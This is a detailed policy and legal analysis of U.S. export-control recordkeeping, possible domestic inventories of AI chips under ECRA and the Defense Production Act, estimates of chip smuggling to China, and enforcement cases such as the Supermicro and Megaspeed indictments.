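Before a server leaves Texas, the exporter or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information through the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof of filing. The filing lists the license number, ECCN, parties, destination, quantity and value. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs can see the filing, but the government does not publish it.

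Exporters of AI chips generally do not have to enter serial numbers in the filing, although exporters of used cars must enter each vehicle's identification number. Shipments to Canada usually need no filing unless they require a license, so since November 2026 a company has generally been able to truck H100s from Texas to Toronto without a filing. Chips that go from Taiwan to an Asian server factory and on to a customer in Malaysia don't appear in the filing system because they were never in the United States.

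License applications also show the buyer's plans, including the quantity, end user and intended use, often with a signed statement from the buyer. Many sales to China require an end-user statement from China's Commerce Ministry as well. But a license only sets the maximum a company may ship, and the company may ship less or nothing, as happened with many of the AI chips that BIS approved for China.

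Most other records stay in company files, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees them only if it asks. The bureau's *Part 762* requires companies that take part in an export to keep contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and most other papers about the transaction, including the negotiations. They must also keep such records for any later reexport, in-country transfer or diversion that they know about.

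The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to keep export records for five years from the export, the latest known reexport or transfer, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. The Census Bureau's *Record Retention* (2013) gives the same period for its own export documents but counts from the date of export. If a Texas seller ships a server in March 2027 and learns that the buyer sent it to Thailand in June 2029, the Census period ends in March 2032 and the BIS period in June 2034. Even after that, the seller may not destroy records that an agency has requested. Otherwise, it may destroy them even if the chip still works. A seller that exported an A100 in November 2021 and heard nothing more about it could destroy its records in November 2026.

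Part 762 also does not require some details that would help investigators trace a chip. Exporters must record the serial number of each gun but not of each chip. If a chip seller lists serial numbers on an invoice anyway, it must keep the invoice. Warranty certificates can link a particular product to a customer, but BIS exempts them from the recordkeeping rules, except for certain guns under warranty at foreign addresses. A company that stores its records as digital images must be able to find a transaction by party, country or document number, but the rules do not require it to search by serial number.

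### Why shipment records don't give a count

Suppose the Malaysian operator imports 2,000 H100s from Texas. In the first year, nine fail and the seller ships replacements. The operator then sells 300 chips to a company in Thailand. The export filings add up to 2,009 chips, but the operator has 1,700. (Nine failures would be typical. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.)

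To detect missing chips, investigators need to compare import records with a count of the chips on site. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting chips, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats the difference of 50,000 as possible smuggling. The difference isn't proof, because some chips might have been in storage or in transit.

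BIS requires data centers with validated end user status to keep current inventory logs and send it reports twice a year, so it can compare the chips on hand with the deliveries and ask about any shortfall. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend these requirements to other foreign recipients.

Part 762 already imposes a similar duty in a very different case, on companies with a Treasury license to export certain goods to Libya. They must record where the recipient will use the goods, who may have temporary access to them, and when the goods wear out, go to another country or return to the United States. BIS therefore has a model for tracking an item throughout its life, but has not applied it to AI chips.

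### Where the records stop

ECRA's definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer determine when these duties begin. The following cases all start inside the United States:

| Event | Export? | License | Export filing | EAR records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Texas company sells 1,000 H100s to a company in Ohio | No | No | No | No |
| A Chinese engineer at the Texas company studies controlled chip designs | Yes, a deemed export | Depends on the technology | No, because nothing ships | Yes |
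| The Ohio company secretly ships 200 of the H100s to China | Yes | Required but missing | Required but missing or false | Required but unlikely to be honest |

#### The domestic sale

The sale to Ohio creates no export record, even if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary. Part 762 covers "any other transactions subject to the EAR", which more sensibly means transactions that the EAR regulate, such as the text's example of services for a foreign weapons program. Every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, so a stricter reading that covered every sale of such items would require a shop to keep export records for each pencil it sold.

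But if the Texas company knows that the buyer plans to export the chips illegally, General Prohibition Ten forbids the sale, even though both companies are American. A seller with good reason for suspicion should therefore ask questions and keep a record of the answers, but an ordinary sale gives it no such reason.

The government may have an earlier record of the same chips. If they came from Taiwan, an importer declared them to Customs. Since January 2026, an importer of H200s has also presumably had to identify an exempt use to avoid the 25 percent tariff. But a customs entry records the chips' arrival, and nobody has to update it when the importer sells them. The tariff doesn't cover B300s, so it gives Customs no reason to ask about them.

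#### The foreign employee

The engineer's access to the designs is a deemed export, so the company must keep records of it. The company may not need a license, because BIS exempted deemed exports from its main license requirement for advanced computing technology when it expanded the chip controls in 2023. Another control might still require one.

Deemed export records would not help anyone count chips. Letting a Chinese engineer in the United States read an H100's design can be a deemed export, but only letting the engineer run programs on the chip is not. The EAR can therefore require a record when the engineer reads the design, but not when a Chinese-owned company in Ohio buys a thousand of the chips.

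#### The smuggled chip

A smuggler who exports a chip from Ohio to China without a license breaks the law, but investigators may not learn of the shipment until the chip turns up in Shenzhen. They would then have to trace the chip by its serial number, asking Nvidia who bought it, then asking that buyer who bought it next.

American police trace guns in much the same way. Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to record who buys each gun, so the police can usually trace a gun at least to its first retail buyer. No export rule requires a domestic chip reseller to keep an equivalent record. Companies normally keep invoices for tax and accounting, but a small reseller may not have recorded which serial numbers went to which customer.

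### Could BIS count domestic chips under ECRA?

ECRA does not mention an inventory. The best argument for one rests on section 4813(a)(8), in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*:

1. The Secretary of Commerce must require such information from US persons as is "necessary to carry out this subchapter".
2. Carrying out the subchapter includes preventing unlicensed exports of advanced chips.
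3. BIS cannot do this without knowing who holds such chips in the United States.
4. BIS may therefore require the holders to report them.

The first two steps are sound. Congress did not limit the information power to exporters, so a company cannot refuse just because it has never shipped anything abroad.

The third step is much weaker. BIS has enforced chip controls since 2022 without a domestic inventory, so a company could argue that the information is useful but not necessary. The known smuggling cases partly support this argument. Epoch AI's database covers alleged smuggling of chips with the computing power of roughly 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Megaspeed and one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, account for about 252,000 of that total, or 89 percent. Both allegedly ran through companies in Southeast Asia, so an inventory of chips in the United States would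 not have revealed that those chips were missing.

Some smaller cases are more helpful to BIS. Hao Global, a Texas company, diverted 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, according to a plea deal cited by Epoch AI. BIS could use such cases to justify asking distributors about their large domestic sales, because a smuggler inside the United States has to buy the chips from a seller. It would have more trouble justifying a permanent obligation on every hospital and university that owns an advanced chip.

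Because of section 4821, a company that sued to block the demand would probably lose. A company could instead refuse to answer and make BIS go to court to enforce a subpoena. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand reports just to assure itself that companies are obeying the law. But the inquiry must be within the agency's authority and the information reasonably relevant, so BIS would still have to connect domestic ownership to exports.

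Advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers, so a manufacturer would have difficulty arguing that the identification mentioned in section 4813(a)(9) was not feasible. But BIS can't tell from an identifier who has the chip. Paragraph 11 directs the Secretary to monitor "shipments and other means of transfer", without the word "in-country" that Congress used elsewhere. BIS could argue that a domestic sale is a transfer too, but one missing word is weak support for that reading in a statute about exports.

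To apply the January 2026 cap on H200 sales to China, BIS has already asked for one domestic figure, the amount the seller has shipped to American customers. BIS can demand this because the seller wants a license. The figure covers only products that someone has applied to export, and it shows total sales, not who owns the chips now. Still, the cap is the clearest example of BIS using its export powers to learn about chips in the United States.

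### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial mobilization, is a better legal basis for a domestic inventory. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The President has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains.

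Section 705 covers companies whether or not they export, and its phrase "necessary or appropriate" is looser than ECRA's wording. The government must still connect the information to the purposes of the DPA, but that is fairly easy for AI chips. Congress expressly allowed studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and the armed forces increasingly depend on computing. The DPA also lets the President put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, so officials who might have to find computing power in a crisis have good reason to learn in advance where it is.

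Commerce must first make sure that no other agency has adequate data. The absence of an inventory makes this condition easy to meet.

#### From surveys to standing reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries, including the artificial intelligence sector in 1994. It has also surveyed the chip industry under section 9904 of a 2021 defense act. The agency's *BIS Microelectronics Assessments* describes that survey as mandatory and covering the design, manufacture and end use of chips. BIS finished its first report in December 2023 and began asking American industries about their use of older Chinese-made chips in January 2024. These surveys show that the government can require domestic companies to answer questions about chips, but BIS used them to study supply chains and did not create a register of chip owners.

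President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed Commerce to use the DPA to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, which is the closest any federal measure has come to a domestic inventory.

The order covered only very large clusters. Its provisional threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, with fast connections between the machines. Reaching that would take about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or 51,000 at their 8-bit speed, and the order did not specify which precision to use. At the B300's 4-bit speed, it would take about 6,700 chips. A company with 5,000 H100s would not have had to report them, though it would have more than six times the computing power that BIS now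 treats as significant when a Chinese tenant rents it abroad.

The Institute for Law & AI found that Commerce had begun requiring reports about AI models by late January 2024, without publishing a rule. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made reports on models and clusters quarterly. BIS had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but section 705 stayed the same. A later President could give the instruction again, and critics would raise the same arguments. They said that the DPA concerns production and that AI was not a national emergency, but the Institute for Law & AI considers both arguments legally dubious. It gives more weight to the fact that earlier surveys were snapshots, while the 2023 order required information "on an ongoing basis". It also notes that President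 George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to collecting industrial data from American companies in peacetime.

The text of section 705 probably allows the government to require repeated reports, since it authorizes regulations and does not limit the government to one request. But a company would have a better chance of challenging a DPA rule than an ECRA rule. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but not from the APA's chapter on judicial review. A court could therefore apply *Loper Bright* and decide for itself whether a permanent chip register helps to administer the DPA. The government's case would be strongest if it used the register to plan for defense needs and weakest if the register served mainly to catch smugglers, which is ECRA's purpose.

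Enforcement is also weak. A company that willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of at most $10,000, though an individual can also face up to a year in prison.

#### An authority with an expiry date

The DPA, unlike ECRA, expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress had extended it to September 30, 2026, and made only four sections permanent; section 705 is not one of them. A stopgap funding law moves the date to December 11, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the President signed the law on September 2. The administration was still using DPA money in October, most recently for a natural gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production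 Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

Section 705 therefore appears to be in force in early December 2026, but only for a few more days unless Congress acts. The DPA has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A lapse would do little harm to a survey BIS had already finished, but it would be much worse for a register, because companies could stop reporting sales and the entries would soon be out of date.

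The Institute for Law & AI lists the DPA as a possible basis for tracking AI hardware, but lists export controls only as a basis for licensing it. It concludes that a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing AI would almost certainly need new legislation. Existing law is more promising for an inventory alone. BIS could probably use the DPA for a one-time count of chips in large data centers, and perhaps for regular updates, but a permanent record of every owner would need a firmer legal basis.

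### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

How much an inventory would intrude on privacy depends on what the government asks for. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would check how companies use their chips, how those people would protect what they learned, and whether the checks would violate privacy or proprietary rights. They mainly address proposals to monitor what chips are doing, including a possible national database of chip use, access and location. An inventory listing only owners, addresses and quantities would reveal much less.

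Even a simple register of all chips under 3A090.a would cover gaming cards like the RTX 4090, so it could include many private individuals and their homes. The government could avoid this by covering only data center chips or setting a minimum quantity. It would also need to be careful about inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police examine hotel guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand first. The hotels did not dispute their duty to keep the records.

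For AI companies, the bigger concern is secrecy. A competitor that knew how many chips a company had, and when more would arrive, could estimate how large a model the company could train. Foreign spies would want the register too, and a saboteur could use it to choose targets. Section 705 makes it a crime to disclose confidential information without authorization, but the President can allow disclosure when the national defense requires it. Companies also have a recent reason to doubt promises of secrecy, since Mast published confidential licensing figures in November 2026. The government could reply that AI companies often announce the size of their largest data centers themselves.

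The burden would depend on how many holders had to report. Large data centers already track their equipment, so listing it every six months would not be especially hard. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, an operator with a million chips would have to record about 4,500 replacements annually. Reporting would be harder for small resellers, and BIS would have to identify them all. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, although the administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027.

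A minimum quantity would reduce the cost but give smugglers an obvious way to avoid the register. If only holders of 1,000 or more chips had to report, a smuggler could buy 200 through each of ten companies. Requiring distributors to report repeated or unusual purchases would catch this better, because there are fewer distributors and they know who is buying.

### Estimating without a count

Outsiders have tried to estimate smuggling from court cases and journalism. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

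Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. It first listed the diversions publicly alleged in 2024 and 2025. It then reduced the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, and increased it to account for undetected smuggling. Its assumed detection rate ranges from 10 to 80 percent, with a median of about 25 percent, though a note gives the upper end as 60 percent.

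The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. As a simplified example, suppose that half of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the listed cases reached China. If investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, the total that reached China is about 176,000. At 25 percent it is 564,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full model gives a similar range for this method, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. Epoch AI's detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

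In its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. It assumed between 38 and 150 vendors for 2024, and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI then combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first because it relies more on documented cases.

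Its estimates are somewhat higher than two earlier ones, by the Washington think tank CNAS and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

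These estimates are not fully independent, so their similarity is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modeled Chinese sellers much as CNAS had. All of them also depend on what prosecutors and journalists happened to find.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) describes 132 listings for controlled chips that CNAS found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities on offer implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that these data were probably unreliable.

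The estimates are good evidence that chips are being smuggled on a large scale. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is far more chips than a few people could carry in suitcases. But the range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a secondary source of chips for China or its main one. A domestic inventory would narrow the range only a little, by showing how many chips had disappeared inside the United States. Counting the chips at data centers in Southeast Asia would narrow it more.

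### Registers and transfer notices

CNAS proposed that BIS require companies to notify it of exports, reexports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips, and thinks BIS could do this with its existing powers. That is probably right for chips outside the United States, since ECRA covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A sale between two companies in Malaysia is an in-country transfer if it changes the end user.

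If a distributor in Singapore sold 500 H100s to a Malaysian company, which resold them to another a month later, BIS would receive two notices and could ask why the first buyer had not kept the chips. At present, BIS might learn of the second sale only if the companies applied for a license or it investigated them. The second seller might lie or send no notice, but BIS would still know whom to question if the chips could not be found.

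Avellar and Grunewald go further and propose a central register of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS could use other ways of checking location, but could also select chips from the register at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. They want the register to cover reexports as well as exports from the United States, but recognize that some foreign governments and companies may not cooperate.

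Serial numbers alone would not be enough. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put labels and serial-number stickers on non-working copies of servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. A register would work better if it also used the cryptographic identifiers inside the chips, which are harder to copy than stickers.

Both proposals concern exported chips, so neither would by itself create a domestic inventory. To cover the sale from Texas to Ohio, the government could require the manufacturer to register each data center chip when it was first sold, and require each later seller to report the new owner. Reports of transfers alone would miss chips that their current owners kept. Epoch AI's figures imply a worldwide stock equivalent to about 22 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the government would have to start by asking owners which chips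 they already had.

### What an international agreement would need

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose first establishing where AI chips are at a particular time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring chip factories. Inspectors would then use cameras or devices on the chips to check that the chips stayed there. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because few companies can make advanced chips, while developers may be able to spread one training run across many small sites.

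The first count matters because inspectors can watch only the chips they know about. Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and one of them declares a million H100s but has another 50,000. Inspectors could account for every hour of work on the declared chips and still miss a violation, even though the starting count was off by only 5 percent. The hidden chips could complete a run of the banned size in about 23 days at full speed, or about two months at a more realistic 40 percent.

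Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. In 1992, North Korea initially declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectors' samples did not match North Korea's account of how it had produced the material, and the inspectors could not establish how much it had. AI chips would be harder to verify in one respect, because they leave no radioactive traces to sample.

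China's starting count would be uncertain because of smuggling. The two ends of Epoch AI's range differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, far more than the hidden stock in the example. The United States would also have trouble with its own declaration, because it could add up what Nvidia and AMD had sold to American customers but would not know who had since resold, exported or scrapped the chips. It would first have to require American companies to report where their chips were, under the DPA if that was still in force or under a new law.

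## Enforcement powers and how they have been used

BIS might learn from a register that chips had gone missing, but investigators would still have to prove who moved them. The government's powers to do so come mostly from sections 4819 (penalties) and 4820 (investigations) of ECRA.

### Penalties

Section 4819 makes it unlawful to violate ECRA, the EAR or the terms of a license, and to attempt, cause or help with a violation. It also prohibits lying to officials and failing to keep required records. BIS can therefore penalize a seller for a false end-user statement without proving that a chip reached China.

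The maximum penalties, from GovInfo's *Penalties*, apply to each offense or violation:

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | Court | $1 million |
| Prison, for individuals | Court | 20 years |
| Criminal forfeiture | Court | Property used in the crime, its gross proceeds and the exported items |
| Civil fine | Commerce | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
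| Loss of licenses or export privileges | Commerce | No fixed limit in a civil case |

University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* explains that the government generally adjusts the $300,000 figure for inflation each year. It rose to $374,474 in January 2025. The adjustment matters little for AI servers, because the maximum penalty is twice the sale's value once a sale exceeds about $187,000, and a single eight-chip H100 server usually costs more than that.

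Civil fines can far exceed the $1 million criminal fine. For an illegal shipment worth $100 million, BIS could seek $200 million. But prosecutors can also seek forfeiture and, under a general federal law, a fine of twice the gain from the crime.

BIS rarely starts from the maximum. Its guidelines distinguish egregious cases from others and roughly halve the starting amount for a company that reports its own violation. For a $10 million shipment, the starting amounts are:

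| Type of case | Company reported it | Company did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the amount for the company's conduct. Under section 4820, an effective compliance program should ordinarily count in the company's favor.

Losing export privileges can hurt a company more than a fine. A company under a denial order may not take part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR, and others may not supply it with those items. In April 2018, BIS imposed a denial order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that depended on American parts. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. To get the order lifted, it paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow.

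After a criminal conviction, BIS can bar a person from exporting anything for up to ten years, even goods that need no license. Convictions under ECRA count, as do convictions for smuggling, conspiracy and lying to federal officials. BIS can extend the bar to related companies, which makes it harder for a convicted smuggler to keep exporting under another name.

### Strict liability and willful crime

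Commerce treats civil liability as strict, so a company can owe a fine for an honest mistake. The text of section 4819 supports this. Its general prohibition does not mention the violator's state of mind, while the prohibition on dealing in illegally exported goods requires knowledge and the one on evasion requires intent. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit accepted strict civil liability under an earlier export law, and FedEx's challenge in 2022 did not change this.

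A criminal conviction requires a willful violation. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, but not that the defendant knew which regulation it violated.

If a company's employee in Texas misreads the control list and ships an H100 server to China without a license, the company has violated the EAR and may owe a civil fine. If the employee knew the sale needed a license and relabeled the server to hide what it was, that would be a crime.

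If the seller instead ships the server lawfully to a German company that secretly sends it on to China, the German company has illegally reexported it. Even under strict liability, the Texas seller has probably done nothing wrong unless it had reason to suspect the plan.

It also gives BIS little help when a license requirement itself depends on the seller's knowledge, as the one in section 744.24 does. A seller who lacks that knowledge has not violated the requirement, so BIS cannot impose even a civil fine.

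### What knowledge and red flags require

Under the EAR, deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge. A sales manager who suspects that a Malaysian buyer is a front for a Chinese company therefore can't claim ignorance by not asking who owns it.

BIS publishes lists of red flags. Some apply to any product, such as a customer who turns down routine installation or gives a freight company as the final destination. In May 2025, BIS added red flags specific to AI chips, such as a data center that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the servers it ordered, or a customer that began buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls.

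A red flag doesn't prove a violation, and the seller can go ahead if it finds a satisfactory explanation. For example, a new company might show that it has leased a suitable building and hired engineers. If doubts remain, BIS advises the seller to hold the shipment and either contact the bureau or apply for a license.

How much the seller must check is less clear. Checking a website and a lease may be enough for one server, but probably not for a $500 million order from a company founded last month. The EAR contain no formula, so a large seller has to estimate how much checking BIS will later consider reasonable.

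### Investigative powers

Section 4820 lets BIS inspect records and demand other information from anyone subject to ECRA, and subpoena documents and testimony. If a company refuses, BIS can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. An individual who claims the right against self-incrimination may still have to answer, but the government may not use the compelled testimony against that person, except in a prosecution for lying or failing to comply.

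Besides seizing goods, BIS agents can carry firearms, make arrests and execute search warrants. In an undercover investigation, BIS can set up and run a company, which could pose as a chip reseller. According to the United States Code, ECRA also amended the federal wiretap law, and judges can now authorize wiretaps to investigate export crimes.

BIS can issue a temporary denial order to stop a violation it considers imminent, without warning the company first. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. An order is much faster than a prosecution and requires less proof, but the company can lose its suppliers before it can respond.

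BIS must generally keep licensing and investigative information confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore learn about enforcement mainly from court cases and settlements, which leave out investigations that ended without charges.

#### Covert trackers

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. They attached some trackers to shipping boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging or inside the servers. BIS usually takes part in these operations, and Homeland Security and the FBI may help.

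With a tracker, investigators can learn where a server went without entering a foreign warehouse, even if every document is false. But they have to choose a suspicious shipment before it leaves, and smugglers can look for the device. Repacking a server would remove a tracker on its box, but not one inside the machine. Covert tracking is therefore better for following a suspected smuggling route than for watching every exported chip, which would need something like the mandatory location checks that Congress is considering.

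### Who investigates and who prosecutes

| Department | Main work | Main penalties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce (BIS) | Investigates export violations and checks buyers abroad | Civil fines, denial orders and Entity List restrictions |
| Homeland Security | Customs officers inspect cargo; special agents investigate smuggling | Seizure and arrest |
| Justice | The FBI investigates; prosecutors bring criminal cases | Charges that can lead to prison, criminal fines and forfeiture |

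BIS cannot prosecute anyone, but it can seek a civil fine while the Justice Department seeks a conviction for the same conduct. Homeland Security has its own customs powers, which ECRA leaves intact, and can generally search outbound cargo without a warrant.

Officials who obtain relevant information must share it with the other enforcement agencies, unless doing so would endanger intelligence or police sources. A customs officer who notices a strange shipment may not know that BIS has already warned the exporter about the same buyer, and without that information the goods might not be stopped.

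### End-use checks abroad

BIS calls its visits to buyers end-use checks, whether they take place before it grants a license or after delivery.

ECRA lets BIS investigate abroad only in ways "consistent with applicable law". American agents have no police powers in another country, so they need the host government's consent. In China, under a 2004 understanding, the Commerce Ministry arranges the visits to buyers and sends its own officials along. The ministry therefore controls the timing, and the buyer has time to prepare.

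During the pandemic, China prevented American officials from conducting checks for about two years. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would put a company on its Unverified List if the company's government prevented a check for 60 days. Sellers cannot use license exceptions for listed companies. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. The threat seems to have worked, at least for a while. In August 2023, BIS took 27 Chinese parties off the Unverified List after completing checks on them. But a government can still block a check if it is willing to let the company lose imports.

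### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to unlawfully divert servers containing Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department's announcement, does not name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged its connection to the defendants.

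Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers as though for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a license.
4. The defendants and the buyer prepared false documents to get the orders past Supermicro's compliance staff.

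The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In the announcement, prosecutors' clearest figure for diversions is at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They do not say that all the servers the company bought reached China.

The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers in rented warehouses to hide what had happened. Supermicro's auditors came to see the dummy servers in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

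Each defendant faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate ECRA, and up to five years each for conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Their cases have gone differently:

- Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to those three conspiracies and to conspiring to obstruct justice.
- Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports, and is awaiting trial.
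- Chang is a fugitive.

Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three men. Because civil liability is strict, the lack of criminal charges would not by itself prevent BIS from bringing a civil case against the company.

Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to exporting computer parts to Iran and paid a $150,000 criminal fine (Gerut, 2026).

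### The link to Megaspeed

On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who is a fugitive. It also ties the alleged scheme to Megaspeed, the Singapore company already under suspicion. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that Shao used his companies as a front to conceal orders for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

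The new indictment contains evidence about what Liaw knew. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarizes the court papers and other news reports, the server maker put Megaspeed's orders on hold in early 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If proven, this would be strong evidence of a willful violation, because Liaw would have known about the failed checks and arranged a way around them.

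Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed in this indictment. The company says it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, but Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips.

The connection also means that Epoch AI's total for documented smuggling may be too high. Epoch AI listed Megaspeed and Supermicro, the two largest cases in its database, separately, so any servers that appear in both would be counted twice.

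### Smaller smuggling cases

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. According to prosecutors, the company and Hsu used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and received more than $50 million from China.

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. All four lived in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allegedly used a Tampa company to buy chips and sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia. Prosecutors say law enforcement stopped two later attempts to export H100s and H200s.

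Three other defendants allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

In all three of these cases, at least some of the suspects or sellers were in the United States, so American agents could get warrants, question witnesses and seize goods without asking another government. Smugglers who buy chips from a distributor in Singapore and never deal with anyone in America are harder to catch, so the court cases probably understate their share of the trade.

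### Corporate settlements

The largest recent corporate penalties concern the tools for making and designing chips, not finished AI chips. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million to settle a civil case. BIS alleged that the company had sent ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, to SMIC without the required licenses. The company had shipped partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and sent them on to China.

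The shipments took place in 2021 and 2022 and were worth about $126 million, so the penalty was roughly twice their value, the legal maximum. A penalty that large can deter other companies, but it came about four years after the shipments, when SMIC had already had the equipment for a long time.

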